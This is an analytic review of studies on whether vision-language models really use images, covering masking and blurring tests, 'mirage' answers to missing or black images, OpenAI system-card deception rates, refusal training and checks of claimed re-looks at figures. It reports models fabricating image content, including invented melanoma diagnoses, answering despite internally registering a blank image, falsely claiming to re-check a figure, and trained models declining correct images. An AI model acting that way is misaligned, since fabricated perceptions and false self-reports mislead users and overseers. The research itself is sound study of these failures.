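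A version of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown" provides separate figures for present and absent objects. With three quarters of the picture black, Qwen3-VL-8B still correctly rejected 96 percent of absent objects, down from 99 percent, but it affirmed only 58 percent of present objects, down from 95 percent. Its d′ fell from about 4 to about 2, a much larger loss than its accuracy of 77 percent suggests.

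Lan and colleagues also gave the models an entirely black picture, which they call "no image" because some models don't accept a question without one. Accuracy on POPE dropped to 50 or 51 percent for six of the models and 57 percent for Gemma, so the models do use the photographs, and any explanation of the other results has to fit that. When "unknown" was available, LLaVA and all three Qwen models answered no to every question, so the 50 percent doesn't come from random guessing. No is a good answer about a black picture, and it counts as wrong half the time only because the labels describe the original photograph.

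### Hiding or replacing the object

For the finer tests, Lan and colleagues used only questions about objects that were in the image. A detection model located the object and a segmentation model traced its outline. Lan and colleagues then blackened either the pixels inside the outline or the whole box around it. For the swap, Google's Gemini 3 replaced the object with an unrelated one, and 117 photographs remained after manual checks. The table gives the percentage of yes answers, with MME results for comparison.

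| Model | POPE, original | Pixels black | Box black | Object swapped | MME, original | MME, box black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 | 83 | 28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 | 85 | 41 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 | 80 | 35 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 | 83 | 40 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 | 79 | 45 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 | 74 | 20 |
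| Molmo-7B-D | 94 | 67 | 46 | – | 82 | 27 |

Blackening the pixels leaves the silhouette, so the high rates in that condition are weak evidence against the models. The samples are also small, and Qwen3-VL-8B's drop from 99 to 94 percent is a difference of six or seven answers.

Covering the box removes the silhouette, and yes-rates on POPE fell further, to between 44 and 84 percent. On MME the same change brought every model down to 45 percent or less, so the stability on POPE comes partly from its questions. The correct answer is also unclear. In a photograph of a kitchen with a black rectangle the size of a refrigerator, "Yes" is a reasonable guess about what is behind the rectangle but a poor report of what is visible. POPE's wording, "Is there a refrigerator in the image?", doesn't distinguish between the two.

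Swapping in another object settles this, because the image then shows what is in that spot. Qwen3-VL-8B answered yes 84 percent of the time when the box was black but only 34 percent when another object stood in its place, so many of its yes answers with the black box may have been inferences about the hidden area. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate fell only from 71 to 63 percent, so the surrounding scene seems to have influenced its answers more than the visible replacement did.

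Even the lowest swap result, 27 percent, is poor. In the version with "unknown" and the original photographs, these six models wrongly affirmed only 1 to 12 percent of absent objects. A fairer comparison is POPE's adversarial version, where the scene also suggests the absent object. LLaVA-1.5-7B's false-alarm rate there was 12 percent in one earlier evaluation and 26 percent in another, both far below 63 percent.

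Some of the remaining yes answers could be due to the editing. Editing may leave the old object's shadow or reflection, or add something that resembles the object. *ERASCORE* (2026), a study of object-removal software, found that the two tools people liked best filled some of the gaps with invented content. Such artifacts may also affect what a model writes, and *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) traces them into captions and internal representations. A "Yes" would also be correct if the photograph contained a second refrigerator. Lan and colleagues kept only questions with a single, clearly identifiable target and checked the edits by hand, so these problems probably don't explain a rate of 63 percent. They could matter more for the difference between 27 and 37 percent.

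### Why the answer can stay the same while its support falls

The log-odds of "Yes" over "No" can change a great deal without changing the answer. Lan and colleagues call these log-odds, taken at the first word of the answer, the decision margin:

Δ = log p(Yes) − log p(No)

The model says yes when Δ is above 0 and no when it is below. For the 149 questions about present objects, the results were:

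| Picture | Median margin | Median probability of "Yes" | Margin fell (% of questions) | Margin fell by more than 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.12 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Object's pixels black | 2.44 | 0.92 | 86 | 62 |
| Box black | 0.81 | 0.69 | 88 | 67 |
| Object swapped | 0.94 | 0.72 | 87 | 68 |
| All black | 0.00 | 0.50 | 92 | 89 |

A margin of 5.12 means odds of about 167 to 1 in favor of "Yes", and 2.44 means about 11 to 1. In a typical case, blackening the object's pixels therefore removed most of the support for "Yes" but didn't change the answer.

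After the swap, the median margin was still 0.94, compared with 0 for a black picture. The scene alone seems to have been enough to move many answers toward "Yes".

A falling margin doesn't prove grounding, because any large black patch might make a model less certain, wherever it is. To find out how much of the fall is due to hiding the object, a tester can blacken an equally large patch elsewhere and compare the two falls.

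Lan and colleagues also asked models to list the most likely objects in the image and measured the probability that the answer would begin with the object in question. After the swap, this probability fell by 79 percent on average, and the object's median rank among all possible first tokens dropped from 85th to 458th. A low rank is expected even with the original photographs, because a list can begin with any object in the picture or with a word like "The", but Lan and colleagues take it as a sign that models represent the object only weakly. The large fall after the swap is more informative and suggests that the object did affect the output.

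Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, use a similar measurement to detect hallucinations. They gray out the 30 percent of the picture that received the most attention from the model and record how far the probability of the same word falls. A small trained detector combines this with data on how the attention shifts between layers. The detector worked well on captions. On POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B it scored 81.4, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but a simple measure of the model's uncertainty on the unaltered photograph scored 81.1. For yes/no questions, altering the picture may therefore add little to the original probabilities as a way to detect wrong answers.

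### Letting the model answer "unknown"

A yes/no question forces a model to answer yes or no even when the image shows too little to tell. Lan and colleagues therefore repeated the coarse tests with "unknown" as a third option. With three quarters of the picture black, no model chose "unknown" more than 9 percent of the time. With an all-black picture, only InternVL3-8B chose it, for 11 percent of the questions.

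Heavy noise produced a very different result. When noise made up 75 percent of the picture, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "unknown" 81 percent of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78 percent. Molmo did so 16 percent of the time, Qwen3-VL-4B 3 percent, and the other three 1 percent or less. Lan and colleagues conclude that current models have limited ability to express uncertainty. That fits LLaVA-1.5-7B, which did not choose "unknown" in any condition, but it understates the ability of the two largest models. Without the "unknown" option, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 60 percent on the same noisy pictures, and that score would not have shown that the model could recognize most of the questions as unanswerable.

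"No" is the correct answer when a model is asked whether a uniformly black picture contains a chair, so the rarity of "unknown" for black pictures is also weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. When a large part of a photograph is covered, "unknown" would often be the best answer, and the models do look overconfident in those cases.

### The Visual Insensitivity Gap

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) tested six open models on three benchmarks by blurring the part of the image that each question was about. The models' output stayed nearly unchanged on 40 to 97 percent of questions, depending on the model and the benchmark.

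Zhang's method resembles the masking experiments but differs in several ways. Software extracts the main noun from the question, finds a matching region and traces its outline. Zhang then blurs that region heavily and compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

VSI = Σ p(token | original) × log [p(token | original) / p(token | blurred)]

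The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is 0 if the probabilities don't change at all, and Zhang counts a question as insensitive if its VSI is below 0.05. For example, if the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.97 to 0.90 (invented numbers) and "No" takes up the rest, the VSI is only 0.037, but the decision margin drops from 3.5 to 2.2. Zhang could therefore count a case as insensitive that Lan and colleagues would count as a clear loss of support.

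The models do respond to images in general. In Zhang's test of 200 questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5 percent of answers were insensitive to blurring only the relevant region, but just 6 percent were insensitive to blurring the whole picture. The figures near 97 percent come mostly from HallusionBench, which includes many charts and diagrams where the software often had trouble finding the right region. The average on POPE was 42 percent.

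Even 42 percent probably overestimates how often models ignore evidence they should use. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, which have no region to blur. Yet the software returned a region for more than 97 percent of questions, so it must often have picked out something else, unless Zhang's sample was very unbalanced. If the question is about a spoon and the blur falls on a fork, a correct "No" shouldn't change. Zhang doesn't report present and absent objects separately. Lan and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only objects that were present.

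The results are also harder to interpret because two of the models often malfunctioned. On POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated a meaningless token in 67 percent of its answers and Qwen3-VL-8B in 28 percent. Zhang left these answers out of the accuracy figures but kept the questions in the sensitivity analysis. A model that is about to produce the same meaningless output whether or not the image is altered may well look insensitive to the image.

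Zhang argues that the model receives the information but does not use it. On 83 insensitive questions, a simple classifier could tell from the encoder's output whether the picture was blurred, with 72 to 79 percent accuracy. The models' most likely next token changed on only 2 to 11 percent of these questions. Zhang subtracts the second number from the first and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points. But the classifier would get 50 percent by guessing, so an encoder whose output contained no information about the blur would still produce a gap of 50 points if the answers never changed. More importantly, detecting a blur is different from knowing the answer. A person may notice that part of a photograph is blurry and still correctly say that it shows a refrigerator.

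Different models tended to be insensitive on the same questions. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.55 on POPE, which suggests that insensitivity depends in large part on the question. Insensitive answers were usually right. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5 percent of answers wrong in its least sensitive fifth of questions and none wrong in its most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, which tests fine visual differences, however, the error rate was 15 percent in the least sensitive fifth and 25 percent in the most sensitive fifth.

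The clearest failures are much rarer. Zhang found 11 questions across the three benchmarks that three models all got wrong with over 99 percent confidence, and blurring the image had almost no effect. In some cases, the models answered that a plainly visible object was not there.

### Blurring until nothing is recognizable

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred whole pictures in seven steps, until even outlines were indistinguishable, and tracked which answers stayed the same at every step. They tested three models on twelve benchmarks. Depending on the model, an average of 29 to 48 percent of answers never changed.

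On RePOPE, the corrected version of POPE, accuracy fell from 92.7 to 56.8 percent. About half of the answers remained after every step, and 93.3 percent of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues see this as evidence that the benchmark gives credit for answers that don't depend on visual detail.

A simpler explanation is that the model sees well when the picture is sharp and says no whenever it can't find the object. As the blur increases, its yes answers would turn into no, while its original no answers would stay the same. These unchanged answers would be roughly half of the total, and nearly all of them would be right because the model first gave them when it could still see. This would also fit the 56.8 percent accuracy at the strongest blur. With the error rates given earlier, correcting POPE's labels leaves about 1,550 questions whose answer is no for every 1,180 whose answer is yes,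 so a model that always says no would get the same score. The exact match may be luck, but a drift toward "No" would account for all three numbers without any failure to use the image.

Zhou and colleagues required agreement at all seven steps to rule out coincidences, since random yes/no guesses would match the original answer every time in only 1 of 128 cases. This doesn't rule out matches from a model with a default answer, which will match at every step if its original answer was the default. They acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be justified when enough evidence remains in the image.

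### Edits that change the right answer

This ambiguity arises only when the original answer might still be reasonable for the edited picture, so it largely disappears when the edit makes a different answer correct. Zhou and colleagues also used 197 pairs of this kind, such as a normal ostrich and one with three legs, with the question "How many legs does this animal have?" Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same number for the edited picture. Rewording the question as an instruction to count the legs made almost no difference.

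These pairs also provide better evidence than Zhang's classifier that models can have information without using it. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers to read the count itself, rather than the presence of a blur, from the model's internal activity. In about half of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the familiar number, a classifier at some middle layer put most of its probability on the correct one. They then copied internal activity from the edited picture's run into the normal picture's run, which had little effect in the middle layers but moved the model toward the edited count in the late layers. The correct number was often available inside the model, but the model usually still answered with the familiar one.

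*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests models on 452 real photographs edited to remove an essential part of an object, each paired with its original. People verified every edit. The models often reported the missing part as visible. The object's function implies that the part is there, so a language prior favors "Yes" even though the correct answer for the edited picture is "No".

As with other matched pairs, scoring should use the answers for both the original and the edited image. *BEAF* (2024), an earlier benchmark that removes objects from photographs, has a measure called True Understanding that gives credit only if the model is right both before and after the edit.

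Testers should still check that an edit affects only what they meant to change. In *HalluPrism*, Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026) built separate scores for a model's sensitivity to damaged pictures, its confidence without a picture and its handling of the link between picture and text. When they deliberately damaged each of the three across four models and four benchmarks, the matching score moved the most in only 18 of 48 checks. For an object-removal test, the most useful control is a second edit of about the same size that does not change the correct answer, such as replacing the kettle when the question is about the refrigerator. If replacing the kettle changes the model's answer or the margin as much as removing the refrigerator does, the model is reacting to the editing.

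## Withholding the image to see whether the model says so

A tester asks a question that presupposes an image, such as "What color is the refrigerator in this photo?", attaches nothing, and records whether the model points out that the image is missing. A good reply mentions this, because nothing the model writes about the refrigerator can have come from a photo.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "mirage" for a model's confident description of, or answer about, an image it was never given. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, where a model has an image and gets details of it wrong. A mirage can be correct. If a user asks what color a refrigerator is but provides no photo, the answer "White" will often be right.

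A model that fails this test may still use images when it has them, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But if a model describes what it "sees" just as confidently without an image, its descriptions are weak evidence that it perceives an image when given one.

### Phantom-0

Asadi and colleagues built a set of 200 open-ended questions called Phantom-0, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, license plates, floor plans and paintings. They sent each question as text alone, with no further instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether the response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

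The models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of these, which newer models have since replaced. On average, they produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time. The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read the number BYR 3342 off a nonexistent Texas license plate and counted 98 people in a nonexistent crowd. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each citing the structures that would identify it.

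The rates rose when Asadi and colleagues added an instruction similar to those common in benchmark evaluations, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most models then produced mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time. The instruction implies that there is visual evidence, though it might also be expected to make a model check for it. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" had a similar effect. The models reported missing images more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through the programming interface, but adding that line largely removed the difference.

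The test therefore partly measures how readily a model accepts a false premise from the user. This applies to a few of the basic questions too. Asadi and colleagues added "Answer based on the image" to some of them, such as one about the phase of the moon, because they could pass for general questions. The scoring may also push the rates up a little, because it counts a response as a mirage if it neither describes an image nor mentions that one is missing, as in a general explanation of how to read a chest X-ray. These problems are probably too small to explain a rate of 60 percent, but a mirage rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt that produced it.

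### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common single results, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. These diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photo failed to upload, the model could report melanoma anyway.

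It is hard to judge from this experiment how often that would happen. Every request began by falsely stating that there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis", which gave the model a reason to name a disease. The experiment also covers only one model. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer a plausible explanation for the skew. Images tend to get into training data because they show something noteworthy, so a model that makes up a missing image based on the question will tend to make up a noteworthy one.

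### Missing images in OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI tests for the same behavior and classifies it as deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. For the test, it removes all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. The GPT-5 system card reports that OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave deceptive responses to 87 percent of these questions, and GPT-5's reasoning version to 9 percent. OpenAI had trained GPT-5's reasoning version on requests with important content removed, such as a question about an unavailable image, and rewarded it for saying that it could not do the task.

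The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), published with GPT-5.2, gives results for two versions of the test, one with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", and one with lenient requirements.

| Model | Strict requirements (%) | Lenient requirements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8 | 54 |

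OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 had to choose between following the instruction and declining to answer, and put following the instruction first. That accounts for the 35-point gap between strict and lenient requirements, but not for the 20 points by which GPT-5.2 exceeds GPT-5.1 under lenient ones. Strict requirements also made no difference to GPT-5.1, so a model doesn't have to resolve the conflict by answering. Over the same two releases, the rate of deception in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7 to 1.6 percent, so a model can become more honest in general use while getting worse at reporting that an image is missing.

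The deception section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no missing-image test. Its closest test gives the model a task that needs web search when the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This is encouraging, but it is a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra handles missing images, because the missing-image rate got worse from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 while the rate for broken browsing tools barely changed (9.4 and 9.1 percent).

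### Failing to notice, or noticing and answering anyway

A model might produce a mirage because nothing in its processing distinguishes a missing image from a real one, or it might make the distinction and answer anyway. GPT-5.2's results suggest the second explanation, since its responses noted the missing image much more often when the output format left room to do so than when the format was strict.

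Prompts have an even larger effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When Ahmed and colleagues gave it questions with black or unrelated images, it answered as if the image supported the question 45 percent of the time. Telling it to answer directly raised this rate to 90 percent. Telling it to abstain when necessary lowered the rate to 7 percent, and having it first classify whether the image supported the question lowered it to 1 percent. However, with those two prompts the model also declined 38 and 71 percent, respectively, of the questions that had the correct image. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model declining more often in general, which is the same problem as a shifted threshold in yes/no probes.

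Hong and Quan tried to find out where the process fails for each question. They gave nine open models 1,000 questions each, once with the real image and once with a black one, and applied three checks to every pair of model and question.

**Does the black image make the model more likely to say that something is wrong?** Hong and Quan wrote a set of statements such as "The image is completely black." For each statement *a*, they calculated *S*(*a*), the average log-probability per token that the model would write it. Their Latent Anomaly Detection score (LAD) is the largest increase when the black image replaces the real one:

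LAD = max over *a* of [*S*(*a* | black, *Q*) − *S*(*a* | real, *Q*)]

A pair passes if its LAD is above 1.5, meaning at least one statement became more than e^1.5 (about 4.5) times as probable per token.

The Visual Necessity Score (VNS) measures how much the image affects the model's answer. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with the real image and with a black one, the same measure Zhang used for blurring. Hong and Quan average it over the 30 percent of positions in the response where it is largest, and a pair passes if the average is above 1.0.

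To check whether the vision-language model answers or refuses, a language model reads its response to the black image and judges whether the response commits to an answer about the content.

The three checks lead to four outcomes:

- **Perceptual Blindness** (5.6 percent of the 9,000 pairs): the pair fails the first check.
- **Language Shortcut** (18.6 percent): it passes the first check but fails the second.
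- **Visual Sycophancy** (28.1 percent): it passes both, but the model still makes up an answer.
- **Robust Refusal** (47.8 percent): it passes both, and the model refuses or says that the image is blank.

"Sycophancy" has a narrow meaning here, because no user pressed the models for an answer. The table shows how much the models differ. Its second column gives the share of all the black images for which each model made up an answer, regardless of the results of the first two checks.

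| Model | Made up an answer (%) | Perceptual Blindness (%) | Language Shortcut (%) | Visual Sycophancy (%) | Robust Refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 92.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2 | 0.0 | 29.7 | 4.3 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 40.1 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8 | 0.1 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 46.9 |
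| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 34.3 | 44.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.6 | 1.6 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 18.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0 | 5.3 | 14.8 | 71.8 | 8.1 |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4 | 42.8 | 25.2 | 31.9 | 0.1 |

Pixtral-12B is the clearest case of a model that registers the black image and answers anyway. Its average LAD was 3.12, so the statement with the largest gain typically became about 23 times as probable per token. Yet Pixtral acknowledged that the image was blank in only 2 of 1,000 responses.

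Hong and Quan also trained linear classifiers, or probes, on each model's internal activity at the last text token. At the best layer, the probes distinguished black images from real ones with at least 99 percent accuracy in every model. The task is fairly easy, since a black rectangle differs from a photograph in almost every patch. Hong and Quan conclude only that the difference reaches the language model, and don't claim that it affects whether the model answers.

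The probes also suggest that "Perceptual Blindness" is the wrong name. Molmo2-4B accounts for 86 percent of those cases, but its internal activity distinguished the two kinds of image too. The black image made the model barely more likely to say that something was wrong.

Whether these models notice a black image therefore depends on what counts as noticing. Their internal activity nearly always reflects the difference, and in 94 percent of pairs the difference also makes them considerably more likely to say that something is wrong. But they refused in only about half of all cases. A high LAD doesn't show that the model in any sense believes the image is blank, because a statement can become 23 times as likely and still be very unlikely.

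### What the four outcomes can hide

The shares depend on where Hong and Quan set the thresholds. Raising the VNS threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the share of Visual Sycophancy from 35.8 to 14.7 percent. The order of the checks also affects the shares. About 500 of the 1,672 pairs labelled Language Shortcut were refusals, because that label is applied before the response is checked. This is why LLaVA-NeXT-7B made up answers for only 14 percent of the black images, yet its share of Robust Refusal is just 66 percent.

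It also affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that larger models of the same generation make up answers more often. This is true of Llama-3.2, whose share of made-up answers rose from 45.8 percent in the 11B model to 76.4 percent in the 90B model. In Qwen2.5-VL, that share fell from 45.8 percent in the 7B model to 40.4 percent in the 72B model, even though Visual Sycophancy rose from 25.5 to 40.1 percent. Fewer pairs stopped at Language Shortcut, so more were left to count as Visual Sycophancy.

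The newer Qwen3-VL models refused far more often than either. Hong and Quan suggest that this is due to a change in post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model responds, but they can't separate its effect from that of other changes between the generations.

A black image isn't quite the same as no image, because a plain "No" can be correct, as in Lan and colleagues' tests. Of the 1,000 questions, 350 came from POPE, which asks whether an object is in the image. Results also depend on what replaces the original image. When Hong and Quan used random noise instead of black images, the share of images for which Qwen2.5-VL-72B made up answers fell from 40 to 9 percent, while the share for Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 46 to 68 percent.

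### When refusals counted as fabrications

Earlier versions of Hong and Quan's paper reported that Visual Sycophancy made up 75.9 percent of pairs and that Robust Refusal never occurred. The current version withdraws both claims. It keeps the same experiments but changes the third check.

The old check didn't read the response. It used a Competition Score (CS), which compares the probability of the model's own response *R* to the black image with that of *a\**, the prepared statement that had gained most:

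CS = *S*(*R* | black, *Q*) − *S*(*a\** | black, *Q*)

The old rule labelled 4,299 refusals as Visual Sycophancy. It applied that label whenever CS was above 0, on the assumption that any response to a black image must be a fabrication, but many responses were refusals in the model's own words. The model chose the most probable token at each step, so its response nearly always scored higher than a sentence someone else had written. CS was above 0 for 6,827 of the 6,828 pairs that reached this check.

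Comparing two results for Qwen3-VL-32B could have exposed the error. The model had made up an answer for 1.1 percent of black images, but the old rule put 98.9 percent of its pairs under Visual Sycophancy. Across the nine models, the more accurate ones had seemed to show more Visual Sycophancy (a rank correlation of +0.60), but after the correction they show less (−0.65). Measuring refusals by comparing probabilities with a fixed list of sentences risks the same mistake, because a model can refuse in words that aren't on the list.

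Two people who didn't know the labels read 150 responses, 50 from each of the first three outcomes under the old labels. Under the corrected labels, they found that 96 percent of the Robust Refusals acknowledged the blank image. But 20 of the 25 Visual Sycophancy responses they agreed on gave a direct answer with no sign that anything was wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reader usually can't tell such an answer from one based on a real image.

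### Are there two kinds of mirage?

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue that mirages come from two failures. In the first, which they call textual bias, a model answers from its language prior without any visual representation. In the second, it forms a "spurious image", which is internal activity representing visual content that isn't there, and answers from that. A model that answers "white" to a question about a refrigerator when it was given no image might be doing either. Removing guessable questions from a benchmark could reduce the first failure but probably not the second.

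Ben-Levi and colleagues labelled responses that models gave when they had the image. A response was mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and non-mirage-like if the model said it couldn't tell without the image. GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased each question four times, and sometimes the new wording alone changed the label. Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes on the resulting pairs of responses, which had the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels.

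Across three benchmarks and two models, ordinary linear probes on the main stream of internal activity got 57 to 75 percent of the labels right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Probes that used the difference between the two members of a pair got 71 to 97 percent. The difference probes did best on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions whose text gives few clues to the answer, and worse on benchmarks whose questions contain more clues. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that spurious images are more common on VQA-RAD and textual bias is more common on the others.

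There is fairly good evidence that the model's internal activity tracks the labels, but only weak evidence for two separate failures. The labelling rule counts an unchanged answer as mirage-like even if the image confirmed what the model already expected. The benchmarks also differ in format and subject, which could affect how well probes work. A more direct test would check whether the internal activity during a mirage resembles the activity that a matching photograph produces, and whether disrupting that activity prevents the mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the distinction between the two failures a hypothesis and leave causal tests to later work.

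### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives models little reason to object. Suppose one model makes the best possible use of the image *V* and the question *Q* to predict the answer *A*, and another makes the best possible use of the question alone. The difference between their average prediction errors is

H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = I(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

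where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the questions nearly give the answers away, this difference is small, and training barely favors the model that uses the image. In addition, the usual training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model never gets a worse score for how it responds to one.

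Their remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the projector to match each question with its correct image among five candidates. The second pairs each question in turn with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. For a question about a chest X-ray, the wrong images might be another chest X-ray and a scanned document. The model learns to answer when given the correct image and to decline otherwise.

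Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 new questions, each with the same four kinds of image. They extended the word "mirage" to any answer that treats a black or wrong image as if it supported the question. GPT-5.5 judged the responses using a caption of the image the model had received. Across 15 training runs on 10 base models, the mirage rate fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent.

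The table gives averages over four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The drawback was that the model declined 14.8 percent of questions with the correct image, up from 2.6 percent. The d′ values are calculated from these averages, with a hit defined as declining to answer when the image is unsuitable and a false alarm as declining when it is correct.

| Image supplied | Mirage rate before (%) | Mirage rate after (%) | d′ before | d′ after |
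|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Wrong, from another domain | 23.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Wrong, from the same domain | 37.5 | 24.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The improvement on black images is real and large. For wrong images of the right kind, the mirage rate seems to have fallen only because the model declined more often in general, and there is no sign that training made it better at recognizing such images. The drop in d′ from 2.3 to 1.7 may not be real, though, because a response that correctly described the wrong image didn't count as a mirage even if the model hadn't declined.

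The share of questions that trained models decline despite having the correct image also varies a lot between runs, from 3.5 to 25 percent across the four Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs. One InternVL3-8B run had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9 percent, but with the correct image it declined 44 percent of questions and its accuracy fell from 53 to 36 percent. A trained model's response that a correct image doesn't show what the question asks about is also a false self-report.

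In further experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the second training stage alone brought the mirage rate on a development set down from 45 to 6 percent, about as low as both stages together. Training only on correct images raised it to 96 percent. That fits the argument that ordinary training encourages mirages, but this training may also have taught the model to give short, direct answers, which raise the rate by themselves. Adding only black images to the training data removed mirages on black images, but the rate on wrong images was still 92 percent. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images hardly helped, and the mirage rate was 77 percent. A model that has learned to decline one kind of unsuitable input may therefore still answer confidently about another.

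A filter can achieve a similar trade-off without retraining. Ahmed and colleagues screened inputs with SigLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image and a text match. This reduced mirages to 6 percent but also rejected 26 percent of correct images. The trained model had the same mirage rate and declined slightly more of the correct images (29 percent), but it correctly answered 45 percent of the questions with correct images, compared with 38 percent for the filtered model.

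Some of the remaining mirages on wrong images of the right kind may be scoring errors. Two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 for black images, and the automatic judge tended to report too many mirages. Some mix-ups are also impossible to detect from the image. If someone asks whether an X-ray shows pneumonia but attaches another patient's X-ray by mistake, the model can examine the image properly and give a well-grounded answer that is still wrong for the intended patient.

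## Testing claims about having looked and about where an idea came from

A model can misreport how it used an image even when it has the right one. Models that write out their reasoning often include a line such as "Wait, let me check the figure again", and most readers will assume that the model then looks again. Similarly, "I see a refrigerator" implies that the model got the idea of a refrigerator from the photograph.

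### Swapping the image before the second look

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a method called VisualSwap to test whether a model that says it is looking at an image again actually does so. The model reasons about an image, such as a geometry diagram with an angle marked 60°. They then replace it with a nearly identical diagram in which the angle is 50°, keep the model's reasoning, add a line that begins "Wait, let me check the figure again", and let the model continue. If it really checks, it should find that its reasoning doesn't fit the new diagram and change its answer.

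The test uses 800 pairs of images, 200 from each of four benchmarks of mathematical and college-level questions. Annotators made the alternative images with an image generator, changing only details that affect the answer. Five volunteers examined 50 pairs each and found the important difference every time.

Shi and colleagues tested 15 open models. Several come in both a "Thinking" version, which writes long reasoning before it answers, and an "Instruct" version, which answers more directly. The table gives accuracy on the new image with no earlier reasoning, after the model itself announces a check, and after a user asks for one. They tested the user's request on only two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

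| Model | Version | No earlier reasoning (%) | Model announces a check (%) | User asks for a check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Instruct | 79.6 | 61.8 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Thinking | 84.9 | 36.6 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |
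| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | Instruct | 63.3 | 29.0 | – |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | Thinking | 79.9 | 19.6 | – |

The new images weren't simply harder. Each model's accuracy on the two sets of images, tested separately, differed by at most 6.3 points. (The paper's tables label the two sets inconsistently, but with differences this small it hardly matters.)

In all four pairs of models in the table, the thinking version did better than the instruct version when there was no earlier reasoning, but worse after the swap. The amount of retained text seems to be part of the reason. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking averaged 67.5 percent when Shi and colleagues kept only the first quarter of its reasoning, and 34.1 percent when they kept all of it.

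The errors also suggest that the model was following its old text. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking had incorrectly answered 125 questions about the original images. After the swap, it got 80 of them wrong again, and in 72 of those cases it made the same mistake.

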